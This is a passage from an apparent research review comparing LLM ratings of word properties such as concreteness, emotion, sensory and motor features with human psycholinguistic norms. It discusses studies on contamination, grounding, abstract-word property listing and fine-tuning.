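A model can rank words in roughly the same order as people but use the scale very differently. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models on seven properties from the Glasgow norms. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rate the concreteness of *bicycle* at 6.81 and *bid* at 3.42. Llama-3.2-3B gave 4.73 and 4.50, which hardly separates them, while GPT-4o gave 7 and 2.96, a wider gap than people's. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini agreed most closely with people overall. Dominance was again among the hardest properties, along with gender (how masculine or feminine a word seems), and the models did even worse on sensory ratings.

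Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026), in *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, measured both kinds of agreement. They chose 695 English words that children learn early, such as *peekaboo* and *milk*, and 21 properties that adults had already rated. Two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models rated every word ten times. For order, the researchers used the Spearman correlation. To compare how the ratings were spread over the scale, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

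JS = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

Here p is the share of words to which people give a particular rating, q is the model's share, m is the average of the two, and the sums run over all the ratings. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. If people put half the words in the lower half of a scale and half in the upper, while a model puts them all in the upper half, the divergence is 0.31.

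All four models ranked words much as people do for concreteness, imageability (how easily a word calls up an image) and how easily the body can interact with the thing named, with correlations above 0.82. Correlations for arousal were below 0.45. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of bodily interaction had a correlation of 0.83 but a divergence of 0.39, so it ordered the words much as people do but spread its ratings differently across the scale. Selecting words by a cut-off in a model's ratings, such as a concreteness above 4, could therefore produce a very different list from the one people's ratings would give.

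Despite a high overall correlation, the models also failed on grammatical words. People find *of* and *because* more abstract than *in* and *more*, but the models rated all such words as about equally abstract. The ratings can also distort research on how children learn words. The team explains in Asia Research News' *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?* that children tend to learn concrete words earlier, and that some models exaggerate relationships of this kind.

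Hagihara and Miyazawa put all 695 words into one prompt to save money, though they shuffled the order each time. Using a single prompt may explain some of the weaker results, since a model producing 695 ratings in a row may treat each word less individually.

### How many people a model is worth

Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, measures the quality of GPT-4's ratings by the "number needed to beat", the smallest number of people whose averaged ratings correlate significantly better with published human ratings than GPT-4's do. New participants rated items from four published datasets. For each group size, a program drew many groups at random, averaged each group's ratings, and correlated the averages with the published ones.

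| Judgment | GPT-4's correlation | One person's, on average | Number needed to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness in context | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Concreteness | 0.80 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Iconicity | 0.60 | 0.37 | 5 to 8 |
| Valence (how pleasant a word is) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 11 |

The number of people needed to beat a model depends as much on how consistent their ratings are as on the model. GPT-4 agreed with the norms less well on valence than on concreteness, but it took far more people to beat it on valence because individual valence ratings were so inconsistent.

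The value of 11 for valence is also uncertain. The Spearman-Brown formula, with the square of one person's correlation as r, gives the reliability of a group's average rating, and the square root of that reliability is the correlation to expect if the norms are accurate. For concreteness ratings, the expected correlation is 0.79 for two people and 0.84 for three, which fits the observed value of 3. For valence, it is 0.80 for four people, already above GPT-4's 0.75. Trott divided the valence words into 17 lists and had 142 usable raters, or about eight per list, so groups of 11 were possible on only some lists, which may not have been typical. The results also depend on the type of correlation. With Pearson correlations, GPT-4 was no better than one average person on relatedness, while no group size beat it on valence.

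Combining GPT-4's ratings with people's worked better than using GPT-4 alone or a small group of people alone. Trott either averaged GPT-4's rating with the people's mean rating or counted GPT-4 as one more rater. If four people give a word an average of 3 and GPT-4 gives it a 4, the first method gives 3.5 and the second gives (4 × 3 + 4) / 5 = 3.2. Both methods beat people alone in groups of up to five for concreteness, three for relatedness and about ten for iconicity. With larger groups, giving GPT-4 half the weight became a disadvantage, because its errors then counted for more than those of all the people together. Counting it as one more rater avoids this problem.

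### Response bias and individual differences between models

A researcher can simply subtract a constant error, such as rating every word half a point too high. An error that varies from word to word is harder to correct. Kriegmair and Wulff separated the two by having each of their ten models rate each word five times on each property. They treated a rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

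The *word* term is the part of a word's rating that all the models share, such as a high pleasantness rating for *sunshine*. The *model* term is response bias, a model's tendency to rate everything high or low. The *model × word* term is how far one model's ratings of a word consistently differ from what the shared rating and that model's general bias would predict. Noise is the variation between the five repetitions.

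On average, agreement between models about words accounted for 32.1% of the variance in ratings, and word-specific differences between models accounted for 16.9%. Bias and noise made up the rest. The word-specific share ranged from 4.8% for valence to 34.0% for gender. A model's deviations on one property were also easier to predict from its own deviations on other properties than from other models' deviations. Kriegmair and Wulff conclude that models have stable individual differences that response bias cannot explain.

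The method removes only one kind of response bias, a model's tendency to rate all words higher or lower than other models do. Suppose the models on average rate one word 2 and another 6 on a seven-point scale, but one model tends to give extreme answers and rates them 1 and 7. Its average rating matches the overall average, so the *model* term is zero. Its deviations of −1 and +1 are counted as word-specific differences, though they come from its general tendency to use the ends of the scale. The arousal results, with a word-specific share of 22.6%, raise a similar doubt. The prompt used 1 for *excited* and 9 for *calm*, and a model that sometimes reversed the scale would appear to rate particular words unusually.

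The breakdown is still useful for deciding what to average. Averaging repeated answers from the same model reduces noise, and averaging five answers at a temperature of 1 brought all ten models' ratings closer to people's than a single answer at 0 did, by 0.032 on average. But repetition doesn't reduce a model's word-specific errors. Averaging different models should, to the extent that they don't share those errors.

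### Checking for contamination

SimLex-999 has been on the internet since 2015, and the Glasgow norms since 2019. An LLM's training data may include the ratings that researchers later use to test it. The LLM could then score well on the published words but poorly on words without published ratings, which are the ones researchers need it to rate.

The most direct check is to search the training data, but only a few fully open models, such as OLMo 2, make this possible. For other models, researchers can test whether the model can recite the material. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, did this for 21 models and four questionnaires on personality and values. In one test, they gave the name of a questionnaire and the number of an item, and measured how similar the model's answer was to the real text. The average similarity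 was 0.31, no better than the 0.32 they got from a short description of the trait, but GPT-5 reached 0.56. In another test, they hid the key word of an item, and GPT-5 supplied it 79% of the time.

The models also matched items to traits with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. This is weaker evidence of memorisation, because anyone who understands the statement "I see myself as someone who is reserved" can guess that it measures extraversion.

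A similar test for word norms would ask a model for a word's published rating to two decimals. Kello and colleagues came close to this by inviting decimal answers, and found that the models answered mostly in whole or half points and never reproduced the published values. They also argue that recall would not explain why the models did worse on ambiguous properties such as dominance. Both points count against word-for-word recall. However, a model could have absorbed the general pattern of a table of norms without being able to repeat any entry, and tests of exact recall would not detect that.

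Dates provide another check on whether GPT-4 had memorised the ratings. According to OpenAI, the version Trott used had training data up to September 2021, and the iconicity norms appeared in 2023. Its correlation of about 0.6 on iconicity therefore can't come from having read those norms. GPT-4's ratings matched an older, smaller set of iconicity ratings slightly less well than the new one, which would be surprising if it had memorised the older set. Researchers outside a company usually can't verify a model's cut-off date, however.

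Newly collected ratings avoid contamination only if the words are new too. When new participants rate old word pairs, their average ratings are close to the published ones, as the repetitions of RG-65 showed, so a model that had memorised the old ratings would also match the new ones. The Dutch version of Multi-SimLex is a partial safeguard because it has new ratings for pairs from an existing dataset. GPT-4's correlation was 0.76 on this dataset, compared with 0.86 on SimLex-999. Contamination could explain some of the difference, but so could the change of language and the different set of pairs.

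### Averages and individual people

Even without contamination, a model that matches people's average ratings doesn't necessarily behave like a group of people. Averages can hide disagreement, so researchers who want to know which words divide people also need the spread of the ratings.

Kello and colleagues compared the spread of each model's ten ratings of a word with the spread of people's ratings. The correlations ranged from about 0 to 0.5, depending on the model and the property, far lower than the correlations for average ratings. People disagree because they differ in experience and in how they understand the question, while most of the variation in the models' ratings came from which other words were in the list.

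One hundred answers from one model all share that model's word-specific errors. A researcher who analysed them as if they came from 100 participants would be far too confident in the result.

GPT-4 learned mostly from English written by an unrepresentative group of people, and human norms often average the ratings of online workers in a few rich countries. The model's ratings can therefore agree closely with the norms while both are wrong about speakers elsewhere.

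These limits matter little when a researcher only needs two word lists of about equal concreteness for an experiment, and validated LLM ratings are good enough for that. Conde and colleagues advise using LLM ratings to extend human norms rather than replace them. Trott suggests collecting five human ratings per word instead of ten and adding the model's. Researchers still need human participants to study how people differ. Asking an LLM to play many different participants has not been an adequate substitute so far, as the experiment with Mistral's word associations showed.

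## Sensory and abstract meaning in large language models

GPT-4 rates the concreteness or pleasantness of words about as well as a small group of people does. Smell, touch and movement are a harder test, because a model trained on text has no physical experience of them. Abstract words such as *justice* raise a different problem, because they name nothing that people can see or touch, and people describe them partly through feelings and social situations.

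### Rating senses and actions

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four LLMs with people on 18 scales. Eleven were the sensory and body-part scales of the Lancaster norms. The other seven, from the Glasgow norms, include pleasantness, concreteness and size, and don't concern any particular sense or action. The sensory and motor comparisons used the 4,442 words that appear in both sets of norms. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were also trained on images.

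The models received nearly the same instructions as the human raters. When asked how strongly they experienced a word through a sense, however, the models kept responding that they had no body, so the team instead asked how strongly "human beings" experience it. The team also replaced the pictures of the five body parts shown to the human raters with written descriptions. Conde and colleagues left the body-part ratings out of their own tests because of these pictures.

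For each scale, Xu, Peng and colleagues correlated each model's ratings with those of individual people, and compared these correlations with those between pairs of people. The table gives the number of scales on which a model's agreement with people was not significantly lower than people's agreement with each other.

| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
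| Non-sensorimotor (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory (6 scales) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor (5 scales) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the agreement is equal, since small samples can hide a difference. The human benchmark used only 105 pairs of people for each sensory scale and 196 for each motor scale, compared with 22,730 for the others. These small samples should have made the sensory and motor scales easier to pass, yet the models did worst on them.

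GPT-4 accounts for all six successes on the sensory and motor scales. On vision, touch, and hand and arm actions, it agreed with individual people somewhat better than they agreed with each other. Its weakest scale was hearing. In the RSA, the OpenAI models' agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensorimotor ones, but 0.21 lower on the motor scales. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that people seldom write about the bodily side of actions, or that knowledge of actions depends more on having a body.

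These models are now very old (the team collected the OpenAI ratings in May and June 2023), and newer models match people's sensory ratings much better. *The Grounding Gap*, by Odysseas Chlapanis and colleagues, tested 21 LLMs, including leading models from early 2026, against human ratings from an earlier study. That study, *Defining a Conceptual Topography of Word Concreteness* (Troche, Crutch and Reilly, 2017), had people rate 751 English nouns from 1 to 7 on how much they related each one to 14 things, such as colour, emotion and time. The table shows some of the Pearson correlations between the models' ratings and people's average ratings.

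| Model | Sensory (5 scales) | Self-motion (1) | Emotion and thought (4) | Social (1) | All 14 scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
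| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.34 |

The best average correlation, 0.76, is about 0.17 below the 0.93 that a perfect model could reach. Chlapanis and colleagues use a ceiling of 0.87, which makes the gap about 0.1, but that figure is the reliability of the human averages, and the maximum correlation is its square root.

Movement is still the weakest area for the leading models, but the scores are erratic. Gemma 3 12B, which is small enough to run on a single computer, scores 0.69 on self-motion, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.12. The larger model is unlikely to have less information about movement. Its low score may reflect a different interpretation of the self-motion statement from the raters', but this can't be checked with only one such scale.

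### Whether training on images explains the gains

If GPT-4 and Gemini learned something useful from images, their gains should be largest on scales related to vision. To test this, Xu, Peng and colleagues measured how strongly people's ratings on each scale correlate with their ratings for vision. These correlations, which ranged from 0.01 for taste to 0.69 for imageability, explained 70% of the variation across scales in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM 2.

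The team describes the analysis as a pilot because the companies disclose too little about training to isolate the effect of images. GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in size, training text and later tuning, any of which could have improved its ratings. In the comparison with individual people, its largest improvement was on taste, the scale least related to vision. GPT-3.5 fell short of human agreement on taste by 2.79 standard deviations, and GPT-4 by 0.05.

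Models trained on text alone can improve as much. Neither version of Llama 3.1 in the table above learned from images, yet the sensory correlation rises from −0.16 in the smaller version to 0.73 in the larger. Xu, Peng and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, another text model, performs about as well as GPT-4.

A better test is to compare a vision-language model with the text model it was built from. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,400 multiple-choice questions, such as which fruit has the roughest skin. Across four pairs, the vision-language models scored an average of only 2.3 percentage points higher. The best model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, against 86% for people. In a second test, the vector for a sensory adjective had to be closer to that of its synonym than to that of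 its opposite. BERT succeeded on 72% of the items, and VisualBERT, which adds images, on 64%.

In the ratings that Chlapanis and colleagues collected, the text-only Qwen3 8B scored higher than its vision-language counterpart, almost entirely because of the sensory scales, where it scored 0.81 and the vision-language model scored 0.30. Training on images may still help under some conditions, but the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is weak evidence that it does, because a larger text model could have improved in the same way.

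### Describing abstract words freely

In a property-listing task, people write down whatever a word brings to mind, whereas a rating scale tells them which aspect of the word to consider. Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018) gave a property-listing task to 60 German speakers in *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts*. Ten speakers responded to each of 296 abstract nouns, listing about four properties each, and two trained coders sorted the answers. For *sympathy*, the coding scheme classes *hug* as sensorimotor, *friends* as social and *joy* as an internal state or emotion. It classes *sun* as a verbal association because its link to sympathy is only symbolic.

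Chlapanis and colleagues gave English translations of 293 of these nouns to their 21 models and asked for four properties of each noun in each of ten runs. Another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, sorted the answers into the four categories. For each category, they correlated the model's share of properties with people's share across the nouns, then averaged the four correlations. A model that mentions feelings as often as people do overall can still score zero if it mentions them for the wrong words.

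The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an average correlation of 0.38, against an estimated ceiling of 0.97. GPT-5.4 reached 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. Internal states and emotions made up 32.5% of the properties people gave, but 13.5% of those given by each of these two models. Verbal associations made up 26% of people's properties, compared with 45% of GPT-5.4's and 48% of Claude's.

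Larger models did no better, with Qwen3 8B second and Gemma 3 27B last. The models resembled each other more than they resembled people, so combining them helped little. The pooled answers of all 21 reached 0.39. Claude Opus 4.6 rose to 0.34 when the prompt asked for the first things an ordinary person would associate with the word, but all three leading models did worse when asked to recall moments when they had personally experienced the thing.

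### How far the method explains the gap

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agreed with human labels on 67% of the properties, nearly as often as two of the researchers, working separately, agreed with each other (69%). Using the human labels instead changed the models' scores by only about 0.01. But this check covered only the models' answers. Different coders had categorized the German answers and could put one answer in two categories, and the researchers didn't have those answers to recode. If the two groups of coders distinguished emotions from associations differently, some of the gap comes from the coding.

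Translation may also have widened the gap. People read German nouns, while the models were given English translations, which can have other meanings and associations. Harpaintner and colleagues dropped *Pech* because it means both bad luck and pitch, but even a German noun with one meaning can have an ambiguous English translation. Giving the models the original German words would be a simple test of this.

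A second experiment avoids most of these problems. It used 235 abstract English words from a 2024 study by Kelly and colleagues, in which people wrote five clues to help a partner guess each word. That study published nearly 50,000 clues with their human codes. The LLM that sorted the models' clues agreed with those codes 69% of the time, while two human coders had agreed with each other 64% of the time. The best model again reached only 0.37, against a ceiling of 0.92, so neither translation nor coding can explain most of the gap.

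Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract words. But on 119 concrete words from the same study, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53, also against a ceiling of 0.92. This gap is smaller but still large.

The ceiling of 0.97 in the first experiment is probably too high. With ten people per noun, the Spearman-Brown formula gives that reliability only if two individuals' answers correlate at 0.79. In the second experiment, about 30 people described each word and the reliability was 0.92, which implies a correlation between individuals of only 0.29. If the German speakers were equally consistent, the reliability of their averages was about 0.80, and a perfect model would score about 0.90, which is still far above 0.38.

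Instruction tuning explains a small part of the gap. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two small models before and after tuning, using a prompt with three solved examples.

| Model | Average correlation with people | Internal states and emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, before tuning | 0.41 | 23.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, after tuning | 0.37 | 17.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, before tuning | 0.45 | 22.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, after tuning | 0.36 | 17.6% |

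Before tuning, both models' answers were closer to people's and mentioned feelings more often, but verbal associations still made up more than 40% of them. The examples in the prompt may have contributed to the difference, because untuned models copy the kinds of property in those examples more than tuned models do. The companies that make the leading models don't release untuned versions, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on them.

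### What the contrast with ratings shows

The rating and listing experiments used different words and categories, which could have exaggerated the contrast. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with only the 93 nouns and three categories that both experiments shared. Across the 21 models, the correlation with people averaged 0.58 for ratings and 0.31 for lists. These are 78% and 32% of the team's ceilings, or about 67% and at most 34% of the ceilings corrected as described above. The contrast is therefore real, and it also appears with Spearman correlations and RSA.

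This shows that the models' failure to mention feelings is not simply a failure to recognise which words involve them, but it doesn't show that the models know about feelings as people do. A model can learn from text that *grief* is an emotional word, and rating it requires little more than that.

Factors other than knowledge also affect which properties people and models list. People can interpret "properties, situations or associations" in different ways, and a model tuned to give informative answers may choose dictionary-like words. People's lists also don't include everything they know. *The semantic richness of abstract concepts* points out that some aspects of meaning are hard to put into words. Others come to mind especially easily. The four shares must also add up to 100%, so a model with a larger share of verbal associations must have a smaller share in at least one other category.

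Comparing people's own ratings with their lists would make the result easier to interpret. If people who rate a noun as highly emotional don't necessarily list emotions for it, the two tasks measure partly different things in people too, and models may not be unusual in failing to connect them. Both kinds of human data already exist for the 93 shared nouns. In the experiment by Suresh and colleagues, people's lists and ratings agreed well, but GPT-3's lists were closer to people's than its ratings were, the opposite of the pattern in newer models.

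### Fine-tuning on sensorimotor ratings

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested whether a model can learn to give more human-like sensory ratings. They fine-tuned three versions of GPT-4o-mini: one on English ratings of 2,358 words on all 11 Lancaster scales, one on Dutch ratings of the same number of words for the six senses only, and one on 800 of the multiple-choice questions about perception from Yang and colleagues. The table shows RSA correlations with human ratings of 1,572 other words.

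| Version | English words, all scales | Dutch words, senses only |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o-mini | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Trained on English ratings | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Trained on Dutch ratings | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Most of the gain carried over from one language to the other. The team had kept each English word and its Dutch translation together when dividing the words, so the models could not reuse a rating from the other language. Training on sensory ratings also carried over partly to actions. The Dutch version, trained without motor ratings, rose from 0.11 to 0.35 on the English motor scales. Touch may account for much of this, because people usually touch things with their hands.

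Training on the questions hardly helped with ratings. That version was no better than the original on five of the 11 scales, and its RSA correlation for the motor scales rose only to 0.14. Wu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the tasks. But the version trained on English ratings had 25,938 examples, over 30 times as many as the 800 questions, so the amount of training could also explain the result.

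Wu and colleagues describe the result as narrowing an "embodiment gap". The model was given only thousands of human ratings, though, not experience of the world, and some of the improvement may come from learning how raters use the scale. The original model's vision ratings correlated at −0.08 with people's, which is hard to explain by missing information alone, since GPT-4 had done well on the same scale in 2023. But the training ratings contained no direct information about the 1,572 test words, so to rate them correctly, the model had to rely on what it had already learned about them, including which of the training words they resembled.

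### Size and different kinds of meaning

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* found that larger models agreed better with people overall. For Mandarin nouns and verbs, agreement rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 on eight of the ten scales, including perception and movement, but not significantly on emotion or animacy (how strongly a word suggests a living thing).

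The researchers ranked the models by outside estimates of their size, because OpenAI doesn't publish the figures. They take the lack of progress on emotion as a sign that such meaning depends on human experience. A simpler explanation may be that later models had little room to improve. The emotion scale ran from very negative to very positive, and on the similar scale of pleasantness, GPT-3.5 already correlated with people at 0.90 in the study by Xu, Peng and colleagues. The 21 models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested show much the same pattern. In several model families, size brought large gains on the senses, but gains on emotion and thought were smaller and less regular.

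Despite the agreement on ratings, people and models also differed in how the scales related to each other. Space was the scale least like the others in people's ratings, whereas animacy was in the models' ratings.

### Missing knowledge or different use

These results may mean that language leaves out some of what people know about words. People seldom describe how their legs move when they climb stairs, so a model that learns from text has little evidence about it. Studies of blind people support a limited version of this view. Blind people learn a good deal about the visible world from conversation, but Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which blind participants had much more difficulty than sighted ones sorting animals by colour. Unlike a text model, those participants could also learn from hearing and touch.

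Alternatively, models may hold much of the knowledge but not use it as people do. Chlapanis and colleagues looked for this knowledge inside two Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They recorded the features just before the model began listing properties. For most of the 14 scales, the best-matching feature correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, in some cases better than the model's own ratings did. Choosing the best of so many features inflates the correlations, but with 751 words, chance alone should rarely produce one above 0.2. However, the features are less specific than the scales, and one that tracks the sensory ratings responds mainly to food.

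The evidence now favours the second reading for the senses. Qwen3 8B, which was not trained on images, rates sensory content well, and GPT-4o-mini needed ratings for only a few thousand words to rate others well. These results cover only ratings, which are a coarse measure. A model can correctly rate lemons as strongly experienced by taste without encoding anything more about the taste.

Even the small models give fairly good emotion ratings, so missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason their descriptions contain so few feelings. Movement is the least certain case. The leading models could score low on it because text leaves something out or because they misunderstand one statement, and a test with several motor scales would help to distinguish these explanations.

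Fine-tuning would test the second reading more directly. Researchers could train a model on ratings of emotion and the senses, then ask it to list properties for words left out of that training. If its lists became more like people's, the model would have already had the knowledge but not been using it. If only its ratings improved, it would have learned just to answer one kind of question better, as happened when GPT-4o-mini was trained on multiple-choice questions.
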